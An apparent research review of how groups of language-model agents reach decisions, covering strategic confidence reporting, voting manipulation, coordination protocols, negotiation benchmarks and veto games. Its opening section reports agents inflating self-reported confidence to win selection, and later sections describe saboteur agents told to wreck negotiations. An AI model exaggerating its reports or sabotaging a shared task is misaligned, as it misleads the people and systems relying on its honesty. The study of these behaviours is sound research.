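Language models respond to incentives of this kind. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents propose answers to 200 web searches. Each agent reported its confidence, from 0 to 1, that its own proposal was relevant, and the system selected the two most confident agents. When their payoff depended on being selected, agents reported confidence an average of 0.218 higher than when they were neutrally asked to report again. Of the agents eligible for the comparison, 95.8% crossed the cutoff for selection.

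A penalty for inaccuracy reduced the average exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6% of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues explain why such penalties are not enough. An agent that exaggerates by d faces an expected penalty of ηd², where η is the strength of the penalty. Selection brings a fixed benefit b, so an agent gains from exaggerating whenever b > ηd². An agent just below the cutoff needs only a small d to cross it, which makes its expected penalty tiny.

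Two payment schemes that cancelled the benefit of selection worked much better than the accuracy penalty alone. When agents had a tool that calculated the payoff of each possible report, 75.3% crossed the cutoff with only the accuracy penalty, compared with 2.1% under one scheme and 0.8% under the other. However, both schemes require checking a sample of the proposals afterwards for relevance, and nobody can check whether an 8 accurately described a traveller's feelings about restaurant prices.

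The Clarke pivot charge, one component of the second scheme, needs no such check. It makes each participant pay for the loss that their report causes the others. Suppose the three friends combined it with the weighted sum. The friend who wanted Budget would have to report at least 15 to win, if the scale went that high, and would then be charged the 14 points that the others lost, far more than the 8 that Budget is worth to this friend. With honest reports, Moderate wins and each of its supporters pays 1 point, because Budget would have won by 8 to 7 if either supporter had been absent. The charge removes the reason to exaggerate, but the friends would have to convert points into money and pay it to someone outside the group, which few people would do over a dinner.

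Without payments, almost every voting rule can reward a dishonest vote. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a voting rule involves no chance, can produce any of three or more outcomes, and does not simply follow one fixed voter, then in some situation a voter can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The theorem does not apply to a majority vote between two options, but many travel items have more than two possible values.

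Choosing a random member's wish also avoids this problem, because lying about a wish cannot raise the chance of being drawn. However, the draw does not account for how much people care. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, for a broad model of how AI systems affect people, that this kind of lottery can do worse than the best available outcome by an unlimited factor. The loss is smaller on MIND's scale. If three members want different things with scores of 10, 1 and 1, the best choice gives a satisfaction of 10 and the lottery gives 4 on average. In the restaurant case, the lottery loses only 2 points out of 14.

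Agents may not find every profitable lie. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents ranked the partners they wanted, and a rule then paired them. Under the Boston mechanism, which is known to reward strategic rankings, agents that misreported often got a better partner. Under a more complicated rule called EADA, misreporting often left them worse off, even when a profitable lie existed. But exaggerating a score under the highest-w rule doesn't require skill at finding profitable lies.

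### A forced decision with a minority report

The highest-w rule leaves no record of what the losing members wanted or why. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, March 2026) describes a procedure that attaches a list of unresolved objections to every decision, forced or not. Its four agents represent ways of reasoning rather than people. One frames the problem, one explores options, one challenges them and one, the Integrator, combines the results.

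The agents propose options privately, challenge and revise them, and score the finalists against agreed criteria. The discussion ends if one option leads by a clear margin, has enough support or faces no serious objection. Otherwise the agents try again, up to a default limit of two rounds. If they still haven't converged, the procedure applies four tests in order until one produces a single winner:

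1. Choose the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons.
2. Choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the shortfall from what would have been best.
3. Choose the option that remains good enough under the widest range of conditions.
4. Let the Integrator pick one of the top two.

The order of these tests can decide the result. For the three friends, Moderate wins the head-to-head comparison by two to one, and the procedure stops there. If regret were tested first, Budget would win, because its largest loss to any one friend is 7 rather than 8. On MIND's satisfaction measure, the highest-w rule always picks an option that minimises the largest regret.

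The final document includes the chosen option, the remaining objections, a minority report and conditions for reopening the decision. The minority report gives the dissenters' reasons and how confident they were. For the three friends, the document could record that one was worried about the cost, and that the group should reconsider if meals cost more than a certain amount. This could affect their next dinner, though not the first.

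Prakash tested the procedure on 45 tasks, such as software design and policy analysis, and 51% of the sessions ended in a forced decision. This is a high rate for agents with no personal stake in the outcome, although they had only two rounds to agree. 98% of sessions produced a minority report, so in at least 47% of sessions the agents converged and still produced one. Because the report is a standard part of the output, its presence is weak evidence of serious disagreement. Prakash also observed agents inventing tensions in simple problems.

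With the extra structure, the procedure used about 62 times as much text as a single agent, and a language model acting as judge rated its results slightly lower on average, at 8.24 out of 10 compared with 8.84. The procedure did best on tasks that required combining partial information from several perspectives, where it scored 9.56 and the single agent 9.25. On routine tasks it scored 5.39. These averages include both forced decisions and those the agents reached themselves, so it is unclear whether forcing a decision lowered its quality.

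Most of that overhead comes from the deliberation, and a group could keep the written record without deliberating. A minority report seems most useful when the same people will make more decisions together, because it helps them notice if one member keeps losing.

### Freezing the item until someone can decide

A group can also leave the contested item alone and carry on with everything else. The Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol (MPAC) works this way by default. Qian, Fang and Li (2026) published it in April as a common set of messages for agents that belong to different people or organisations. They point out that a single owner of all the agents can settle any dispute, but independent people have no such decision-maker. They must agree among themselves, follow an arbitration policy they adopted in advance, or take the dispute to an arbiter they all accept.

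Under MPAC, an agent announces its plan and what the plan will affect before it acts. A coordinating program compares the announcements and reports any overlap as a conflict. Each agent can then accept or dispute the report and explain its position. At this stage, only an owner or arbiter may settle the conflict. If someone escalates it, only the person or agent who received the escalation, or an arbiter, may settle it. The coordinator rejects rulings from anyone else, and an agent cannot become an arbiter just by claiming the role.

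If nobody settles the conflict in time, the coordinator freezes the contested part of the plan and rejects further changes to it. The software's default time limit is 300 seconds, according to PyPI's *mpac-protocol* page. The three friends could still book a hotel while the restaurant budget remained unsettled. In effect, MPAC's first fallback for a contested item is no deal, and a forced decision follows only if someone has the authority to make one.

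A freeze removes the main reward for holding out under the highest-w rule, because the friend who wants Budget no longer wins automatically. But it favours whoever is happier with delay. A member who doesn't want the trip at all could freeze one item after another. Some items also can't wait, such as a flight whose price is rising.

Qian and colleagues demonstrated the protocol with agents for a father, a mother and a child planning a five-day trip. The father's agent claimed the second and third days for camping, and the mother's agent asked for a $220 boutique guesthouse on the second. The child's agent pointed out that the family had camped the year before and asked for "one fancy night". The agents settled on the guesthouse for the second day and camping for the third. In a separate demonstration, two agents could not settle a dispute, so one escalated it and a third agent issued a binding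 decision.

These demonstrations show that the messages work, but they don't measure how often agents agree, how often they need an arbiter or whether the losing side considers the ruling fair. MPAC has no way to choose the arbiter, so a family would have to decide in advance whether to use a parent, an outside person or another language model, and that decision could cause as much disagreement as the trip. The protocol is still an experimental draft.

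### Drawing lots

A random draw needs neither scores nor an arbiter. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (November 2026), Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek measured how often agents needed a random draw. In groups of two to six, simulated robots each had to reach a different destination on a grid, and the aim was for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. When several robots wanted the same destination, each separately named the robot that should have it. They could not talk, but had the same information about distances. If they named different robots, they tried once more with the names in reverse order. If they still disagreed, the program chose one of the competing robots at random.

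The study tested seven small open models on 100 maps, with five trials per map, which produced 8,511 conflicts in total.

| Model | Agreed on the first attempt | Settled by the retry | Needed a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 9.2% | 0.6% |
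| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 20.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 23.1% | 16.3% |

The retry figures are 100% minus the other two columns. Most conflicts (82%) involved two robots. Two agents picking names at random would agree on the first attempt half the time and need a draw 25% of the time, so Llama 3.1 8B did only somewhat better than chance. Even with that model, the retry settled more than half of the remaining conflicts. A second attempt takes little extra work, so a group may want to allow one before using a fallback.

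Sinishaw and colleagues also compared the procedure with a fixed rule that always gave the contested destination to the robot with the lowest number. For every model, the robots finished between 0.3 and 2.8 steps earlier on average when the agents decided by agreement. Only 9 trials failed, compared with 37 under the fixed rule. A fixed order of priority prevents deadlock completely, but it does not account for how much the decision harms everyone else.

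These agents had good reason to agree, because they were copies of one model and shared a single payoff, so none of them lost anything when another robot won. The low rates of random draws are therefore weak evidence about the three friends, who want different things. For them, the main advantage of a draw is its effect on bargaining. If the fallback were a random member's choice, the friend who wants Budget would have a one-in-three chance of winning by refusing to agree, rather than the certain win that the highest-w rule gives. The other two would still have some reason to compromise, since they could lose the draw.

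### Who picks the rule

Since the rules give different answers, whoever chooses the rule may also be choosing the outcome. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (August 2026), Du tested whether language models treat the choice of rule as belonging to the people concerned. In each case, two people had rated five options and one assistant had to recommend an option for both. The study used a single shared assistant rather than a group of agents, but an assistant forced to decide after a deadlock would face the same choice.

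Du compared two rules. One picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other, called least misery, picks the option whose lower rating is highest. In one case, one person rated option C at 1 and the other rated it at 9, while both rated option D at 4. The highest-total rule ranks C above D, 10 to 8, but least misery ranks D above C, 4 to 1.

The study used 2,000 sets of ratings. Half were random numbers, and half came from real people's film ratings in the MovieLens database. In 1,200 sets, the two rules chose different options. In another 400, both people had the same favourite, and in the last 400, they had different favourites but the two rules chose the same option. Three models each responded to every set under three conditions, giving 18,000 responses. Depending on the condition, the request left open who should decide how to combine the ratings, reserved that decision for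 the users, or gave it to the model.

The table covers the sets in which the rules disagreed. The bottom four rows give the share of recommendations that matched the highest total. Almost all the other recommendations matched least misery.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a recommendation: authority left open | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Made a recommendation: users kept the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
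| Made a recommendation: model given the choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Highest total: authority left open, random ratings | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Highest total: authority left open, film ratings | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Highest total: model given the choice, random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Highest total: model given the choice, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

When nobody mentioned the rule, the models nearly always picked an option without asking how to combine the ratings. When the users kept the choice, the models almost always explained what each approach would lead to and asked which one to use. The request had told them to consult the user if reasonable approaches could lead to different choices, so this second result is less surprising than it looks, but it does show that they can recognise such cases. Given the same request when both people had the same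 favourite, GPT-5.6 Sol made a recommendation in every case, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.5% of cases and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 82.8%.

The models' decisions were unpredictable when they were left to choose. In the case with options C and D, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose C and Claude Sonnet 5 chose D. Du rules out poor arithmetic as the reason, because the models correctly applied whichever rule they were told to use in all 1,500 tests. When Du repeated an identical request, the chosen option changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.0% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. A group that tells an assistant to "choose fairly" therefore accepts a rule it doesn't know, which may change from one request to the next.

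Asking the user doesn't fully solve the problem either. The two people in Du's example are "You" and "Other", and the model asks only "You", who rated D at 4 and C at 1 and so would do better under least misery. "Other" would do better under the highest total. Letting the user pick the rule therefore lets one party choose the outcome. To avoid this, the group would have to agree on a fallback before anyone knows which items will end in deadlock or whom the rule will favour.

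## A development dispute with three to six parties

The travellers in *MIND* settled one item at a time, and every deadlock led to a forced outcome. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), organisations in a dispute negotiate over a whole package and get no deal if they fail to agree. As the number of parties rose from three to six, GPT-4's rate of reaching a deal acceptable to everyone fell from 90% to 33%. However, the larger versions also had far fewer possible deals that everyone could accept, so it is hard to say how much of the fall comes from the number of parties.

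### Six parties and 720 deals

The game adapts HarborCo, a role-play exercise from the 1980s for teaching negotiation. In one version, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. The other parties are the ministry that would help to fund it, the city's governor, the local workers' union, neighbouring cities that fear losing tourists, and an environmental group called the Green Alliance. They negotiate over five issues:

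- the government grant (£2 billion, £1.5 billion, £1 billion or nothing)
- the location of the buildings (offshore, mixed or onshore)
- the environment (some harm, no net harm, or improvement)
- the compensation that Eventix pays to neighbouring cities (five amounts, from £400 million to nothing)
- the preference for union members in hiring (four levels)

A deal picks one option for each issue, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score sheet that gives points for every option, up to a total of 100. If there is no deal, each party receives a score equal to its acceptance threshold.

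Take a deal with a £1.5 billion grant, offshore buildings, an improved environment, £200 million in compensation and two union jobs for every other job. Eventix scores 29 + 14 + 0 + 10 + 5 = 58, which is above its threshold of 55. The other score sheets give these results:

| Party | Grant | Location | Environment | Compensation | Jobs | Total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix | 29 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 58 | 55 |
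| Ministry | 26 | 0 | 25 | 15 | 2 | 68 | 65 |
| Neighbouring cities | 8 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 8 | 46 | 31 |
| Green Alliance | 0 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 50 |
| Governor | 30 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 18 | 66 | 30 |
| Union | 20 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 35 | 76 | 50 |

Only 12 of the 720 deals, including this one, are acceptable to all six parties. But Eventix's agent can't see the other parties' score sheets. In a negotiation from the final version of Abdelnabi and colleagues' paper, the agent considered this deal but switched to a mixed location in case the ministry wanted one. That change alone would have cut Eventix's score to 52, so the agent also halved the compensation, which raised the score to 57. All six parties could still accept the new deal, but the neighbouring cities lost 11 points because of a concession that the ministry did not need.

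In each of the negotiation's 24 rounds, one agent supports an earlier deal or proposes a new one. Each of the six agents speaks four times, and then Eventix's agent makes a final offer. The agents' instructions mention a vote, but none takes place. A program checks the final offer against the score sheets. The offer passes if it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including Eventix and the ministry, which both have a veto.

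García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, point out that this gives Eventix's agent much more power than the others, who can affect the outcome only by persuading it. It also means nobody can block a deal that meets their threshold to hold out for a better one. Negotiations fail because Eventix's agent misjudges what the parties need, so these failures are quite different from the holdouts in *MIND*.

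Eventix's agent sometimes proposed a workable deal but then made a final offer that failed. In every six-party run using GPT-4 with its best instructions, the agent proposed at least one deal that would have passed, but its final offer passed in only 81% of runs. Ending the negotiation at the first workable proposal would have made every run succeed.

### Agreement by number of parties

The three-party game had agents for Eventix, the ministry and the neighbouring cities. Abdelnabi and colleagues then added the governor, the union and finally the Green Alliance, one at a time. The table gives the share of runs in which the final offer suited every party present. The last column comes from checking all 720 deals against the published score sheets.

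| Parties | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral | Deals acceptable to all present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 35% | 66% | 62 |
| 4 | 81% | 20% | 38% | 62 or 32 |
| 5 | 66% | 10% | not reported | 32 |
| 6 | 33% | 8% | 17% | 12 |

These figures are mainly of historical interest because all three models are far weaker than current ones. Some of the failures came from poor arithmetic. GPT-3.5's agents proposed deals below their own party's threshold in 11% to 19% of cases, while GPT-4's did so in at most 1.4%.

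Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each experiment about 20 times, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's overall fall of 57 points is roughly 33 to 81 points. The overall trend is therefore real, but chance could explain the individual steps from three parties to four and from four to five. The 33-point fall from five parties to six is just large enough to distinguish from chance.

The trend does not isolate the effect of the number of parties, because each new party also brought its own demands. All 62 deals that suited the first three parties also suited the governor, but the union ruled out 30 of those 62 deals and the Green Alliance ruled out another 20. The four-party game therefore had 62 acceptable deals if the governor joined first, or 32 if the union did. GPT-4's largest drop came when the Green Alliance joined as the sixth party, so it may reflect that party's demands more than the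 number of parties.

In the smaller games, Abdelnabi and colleagues left out some agents but kept the description of all six parties. Eventix's agent could therefore make concessions to an environmental group that no agent represented.

A fairer test of the effect of adding parties would keep workable deals equally common. The closest example is a game with seven parties, six issues and 2,880 possible deals. About 7% of these deals could pass with one party dissatisfied, compared with 8% in the six-party game. GPT-4 succeeded in 63% of runs, compared with 81% in the six-party game, and its final offer suited everyone in 18% of runs, compared with 33%. The additional party may have lowered these rates, but the extra issue also made the task harder, and both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

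### Letting one party lose

The difference between 81% and 33% in the six-party game comes entirely from the passing threshold. Only 12 deals satisfy every party, but 55 pass if one party other than Eventix and the ministry can be left unsatisfied. Of the 43 extra deals, 20 leave the Green Alliance unsatisfied, 15 the union, 8 the neighbouring cities and none the governor.

The higher success rate includes many agreements that left one party below its threshold, and so worse off than with no deal. This happened in 48% of runs, or about three in five of the agreements. Allowing one holdout stops a single party from blocking a project that the others want, but in this game it also makes the Green Alliance the easiest party to ignore.

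Abdelnabi and colleagues also made agreement harder by changing the thresholds, while keeping the same six parties and the same number of rounds:

| Deals that could pass with one holdout | Deals acceptable to all six | GPT-4: offer passed with at most one holdout | GPT-4: offer acceptable to all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 12 | 81% | 33% |
| 30 | 4 | 65% | 25% |
| 17 | 2 | 30% | 5% |

When the number of feasible deals was cut from 55 to 17 and the number of parties stayed the same, the success rate fell by 51 points. Having fewer feasible deals can therefore lower the success rate about as much as going from three parties to six.

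However, the number of feasible deals only partly explains how often agents find one. In a dispute over a new airport, 21 deals suited all six parties, but GPT-4 offered one of them in only 10% of runs. In another game with 34 such deals, it did so in 81%. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the airport game was harder because nearly every party cared about nearly every issue. In the Aberdeen game, by contrast, the Green Alliance cares only about location and the environment, so its agent can give way on everything else without losing anything.

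### Greedy parties

In the main experiments, Abdelnabi and colleagues told all the agents to prefer any deal above their threshold to no deal, and be open to compromise. They then told some agents to score as high as possible while still aiming for an agreement. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated this test with two other models. The table gives the share of final offers that passed with at most one holdout.

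| Greedy parties | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| The environmental group | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| The company proposing the project | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| All six | 26% | 50% | 15% |

Greed reduced agreement most consistently when the greedy party was the company, which makes the final offer. For GPT-4, one greedy company did as much harm as six greedy parties. The effect of greed in other parties varied by model, and a greedy environmental group coincided with more agreement for two of the three models. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other agents may have conceded earlier or formed broader coalitions in response. Each figure comes from about 20 runs, so noise probably explains some of the variation too.

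Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested a saboteur agent whose goal was to make the negotiation fail. A deal then had to satisfy the other five parties to pass, and GPT-4 achieved this in 63% of runs. When the saboteur was instructed to isolate one party, the rate was 58%, and that party scored lower in the final deals. The saboteur was more effective when its preferences resembled those of Eventix and the ministry, because it could then side with them against its target.

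### Errors, rankings and newer models

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found errors in the software. If the final offer was unreadable, the scoring program used the last readable offer from Eventix's agent. Another error affected weaker models. When an agent left out the markers around its public message, the software sent the agent's private notes to everyone. After the researchers fixed this and excluded runs without a readable answer, the success rate of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 65% to 44%.

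The scoring program also lowered Eventix's threshold from 55 to 45. Under the instructions, Eventix gets a 10-point bonus if everyone agrees, so the lower threshold makes some sense for unanimous deals, but the program applied it in every case. In one published negotiation, Eventix's agent offered a deal worth 49 to Eventix, which all five other parties could accept according to their score sheets. The deal meets Eventix's threshold only if the bonus is counted. Counting the bonus raises the number of deals acceptable to all six parties from 12 to 34, so the easier target may partly explain the published success rates. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the errors do not invalidate the original results.

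Their more serious objection is that the ranking of models changes from game to game. The table again counts a deal as agreed even if one party holds out. The GPT-4 figures come from the original study.

| Game | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-72B | Mistral-Small | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main game | 81% | 85% | 80% | 55% |
| Game 1 (the airport) | 65% | 80% | 25% | 35% |
| Game 2 | 70% | 30% | 40% | 15% |
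| Game 3 | 86% | 80% | 0% | 55% |

Mistral-Small did 25 points better than GPT-4o mini in the main game and 55 points worse in Game 3. A success rate from one dispute is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would fail in another. Estimates vary even for the same model and game. García and colleagues measured an 80% success rate for GPT-4o mini in 10 runs, while Carrasco Pollo and colleagues measured 55% in 20.

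Instructions mattered about as much as the number of parties. GPT-4's success rate in the six-party game ranged from 15% to 81%, depending on which steps it was told to work through before speaking. It did best when it considered what others wanted and planned its next turn. It did worst when it also calculated its score for every earlier deal and listed three candidates, because the agents then favoured deals that scored well for themselves.

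The newest models in the reproduction are two open models from January 2025, trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their final offers passed with at most one holdout in 95% and 90% of runs, so the main game is nearly solved under that rule, but the offers were acceptable to all six parties in only 55% and 65% of runs. Current leading models would presumably do better. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also confirmed with GPT-4o mini that smaller groups agree more often, though their smaller games had the same confounds as the original study's.

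Much of this success may also not depend on negotiation. García and colleagues asked a single agent to make Eventix's final offer without hearing from anyone else, and in many versions of the game it did about as well as the full group. The parties' names and descriptions reveal a lot about what they want. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried a simple program in which each party in turn changes the current deal until the deal meets that party's threshold. In the main game, 47% of the distinct deals the program reached suited all six parties. The game seems to test an agent's ability to find a workable deal more than its ability to persuade others.

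### When parties can refuse

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor in which the agents actually vote. Five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible deals. The parties take turns proposing a complete deal, and the other four vote on it at the same time, without seeing one another's votes. The first proposal with four yes votes, including the proposer's own, becomes the agreement. If none passes within 15 rounds, there is no deal.

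One of the five is a saboteur who secretly wants the negotiation to fail. In the main setting, two of the honest parties are hard bargainers, who hold out for more than their threshold until they have evidence that the others won't offer more. The other two accept any deal that meets their threshold and protects their main priorities. Every game has 8 to 10 deals that all four honest parties could accept.

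The rule allows one holdout, but that is usually the saboteur. The four honest parties must then all agree, so each of them has something close to a veto.

Six model setups played 200 games each. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of games that ended in an agreement with no party below its threshold.

| Model | Games ending in agreement | Agreements in which a party accepted less than its threshold | Games ending in a valid agreement |
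|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% | 47% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% | 41.5% |

The model with the highest agreement rate had the lowest rate of valid agreements, because its agents accepted deals that left their parties worse off than no deal. DeepSeek's results show that neither the saboteur nor the hard bargainers make deadlock inevitable. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Grok respected the thresholds but deadlocked in more than half of their games, so Sarker and colleagues focused on these two models.

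The researchers wanted to know whether agents would agree more often once they knew whom to trust. The same five parties played 20 different games in a row. After each game, every agent rated its trust in the others from 0 to 1 and carried the ratings into the next. The ratings came from one of three methods: a formula based on the agent's counts of good and bad behaviour, a fixed list of criteria, or criteria that the agent chose itself. By the fifth game, agents gave the saboteur the lowest rating in 82.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and method.

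A second setting used new score sheets and had only one hard bargainer. The table shows agreement rates in both settings. The ranges cover the three rating methods.

| | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust ratings | 47.0% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Ratings only | 47.0–53.0% | 41.0–46.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 35.5–45.0% |
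| Ratings and advice on using them | 45.0–50.5% | 50.5–53.5% | 42.5–52.5% | 58.0–68.5% |

Ratings alone did not significantly increase agreement in any condition. Adding advice on how to use them in proposals and votes raised Grok's agreement rate by up to 23 points, but raised Gemini's significantly only in the setting with one hard bargainer. Agreement did not significantly improve when Sarker and colleagues kept the advice but replaced the accurate ratings with random ones or with 0.5 for every party.

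Better advice could also have improved the ratings. To test this, the researchers took ratings that Grok's agents had formed without advice and gave them to Grok agents that had it. In the setting with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points. The agents without advice therefore already had useful information but had not acted on it.

The reason is that hard bargainers often rejected proposals that met their own thresholds. Without trust ratings, they rejected 72% of such proposals with Gemini and 81% with Grok. In many failed games, an honest party proposed a deal that all four honest parties could accept, but one hard bargainer voted no along with the saboteur. With trust ratings and two hard bargainers, this happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's.

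The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur. To act on this, it also needed to infer that if the saboteur is certain to vote no, any other no vote defeats the proposal. The agents mentioned this in their private reasoning in only 0.8% of such cases. Some drew the opposite conclusion, that the deal would fail anyway and their own vote did not matter. Others thought it was too early to settle.

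Waiting can be reasonable for one party. Suppose an agent's threshold is 67, the current proposal is worth 77 to it, and it hopes for a deal worth 92. If rejecting the proposal leads either to the better deal or to none, rejecting it is better on average when the chance of the better deal is above 40%. But the four honest parties' decisions affect one another, and two agents who both wait for their preferred deal can easily run out of time. Without trust ratings, both models took an average of more than 12 of the 15 rounds to reach agreement. A limit of three rounds, as in *MIND*, would presumably have left almost all of these games in deadlock.

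Success rates in this game are not comparable with those in the earlier one, even with similar parties and score sheets, because here a proposal passes only if the parties vote for it. The earlier game checked proposals automatically and passed any acceptable one without a vote. If that check had applied to Gemini's near misses, its agreement rate would have been about 95% rather than around 50%.

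The advice to Grok also seems to have prevented deadlocks without making the parties settle for less. With two hard bargainers, an agreement gave the average honest party about 19 points more than the threshold, both without trust ratings and with self-chosen ratings and advice. Because more games ended in agreement, the honest parties' average gain across all games rose by 28%.

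## Three representatives, one offer and a veto

In the trust experiments, many deadlocks came from voters who rejected deals that would have benefited them. A group can also deadlock when every voter acts sensibly, if the agent making the offer proposes a plan that cannot pass. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, isolated this cause using a game with three agents, four plans and a single vote.

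Each agent represents a group of people and has instructions to get the best payoff for that group. One agent, the requester, makes a public, non-binding request for the plan it would like. Another agent, the proposer, can see each group's payoff under every plan and makes the only offer. All three agents then vote. If any of them votes no, every group receives its fallback payoff.

In one of the published games, the plans had these payoffs:

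| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group | Total | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 | 3 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 | 2 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 | 0 |

The requester voted no and the other two voted yes, so all three groups got the fallback.

### Who blocked the deal

The requester looks like the obstacle only if the two-to-one vote is considered without its earlier request. It had asked for a plan that would have given the proposer's group 10 points more than the fallback and the third group 18 more. The proposer ignored that plan and offered one that would have left the requester's group 9 points below the fallback. Voting no prevented that loss but could not revive the requested plan, because only the proposer could put a plan to the vote.

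The proposer also served its own group badly. The other compromise would have paid its group 57 points and left the other two better off than the fallback. If p is the chance that the requester accepts a loss, the 77-point plan is the better bet only when

77p + 41(1 − p) > 57

which requires p to be above 44%. In Ali's final experiment, the requester faced 83 offers that would have cost its group points and rejected all of them.

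*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses what a competent proposer would do in this position. Its main example is a local official who proposes a school budget that voters can only accept or reject. The official wants the largest possible budget and knows what the voters want, so he proposes the largest one that will pass. By the same logic, Ali's proposer, which had all the information it needed, should have offered the 57-point compromise instead of a plan that was bound to fail.

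Blaming the wrong agent could do lasting harm if agents keep records of one another. One rating method that Sarker and colleagues tested scores each party on five kinds of behaviour. Two would count against Ali's requester: how often a party casts a deciding no vote, and how often it is the only one to refuse. Another, how often a party's proposals fail by the smallest possible margin, would count against the proposer. None of the five depends on what a voter asked for before the vote.

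### Showing the proposer who gains

Ali tested whether a proposer would make better offers if it could see how many groups each plan would benefit. For a plan p and a fallback s, this count is

G(p) = Σ 1[uᵢ(p) > uᵢ(s)]

where uᵢ is the payoff of group i, and each group adds one to the sum if it gains. In the published game, the count is 3 for both compromises and 2 for the plan that the proposer offered.

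The final experiment had 60 new games, all played by Qwen3-Next-80B. In each game, two copies of the proposer responded separately to the same request. Both received the same payoffs, definition of a gain and reminder that an offer needed three yes votes. Only one copy received the counts, and the voters never received them.

| Result of the two offers in the same game | Games |
|---|---|
| A deal passed only with the counts | 26 |
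| A deal passed only without the counts | 1 |
| A deal passed both times | 5 |
| No deal passed either time | 28 |

The counts raised the number of agreements from 6 to 31 and cut the deadlock rate from 90% to 48%. Every agreement benefited all three groups. In all 60 games, the requester had asked for the deal that benefited its own group the most among those that benefited all three.

Pairing the offers prevents chance differences in game difficulty from affecting the comparison. The test of whether the counts helped uses the 27 games in which the two copies got different results. If the counts had made no difference, each of those games would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as 26 to 1 would occur about once in 2.4 million experiments.

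The estimated effect is (26 − 1) / 60, or 41.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 18.8 to 58.5. The interval is wide because Ali calculated it cautiously. The true share of games in which a deal passes only with the counts could plausibly be about 29% to 59%, and the share in which one passes only without them about 0% to 10%. The lower end of the interval comes from subtracting 10% from 29%. A standard formula for paired results would give roughly 28 to 55 points. The counts clearly helped, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

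In an earlier set of 60 games, agreements rose from 1 without the counts to 37 with them. Only the copy with the counts received the reminder about three votes, so the reminder could have caused some of the improvement. The final experiment gave both copies the reminder, which ruled out that explanation. The two sets used different games, so comparing their results does not measure the reminder's effect.

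### Compared with choosing at random

An agent that picked one of the four plans at random would have a 50% chance of offering a deal that benefits everyone. The proposer offered one in 10% of games without the counts and 52% with them, so the counts only brought it up to about the level of chance.

The next table shows the average payoffs that different ways of choosing an offer would produce in the published game if agents accepted any gain and rejected any loss, as Ali's voters did.

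| What the proposer offers | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan that pays its own group most | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| A random plan | 47.5 | 47.3 | 48.5 |
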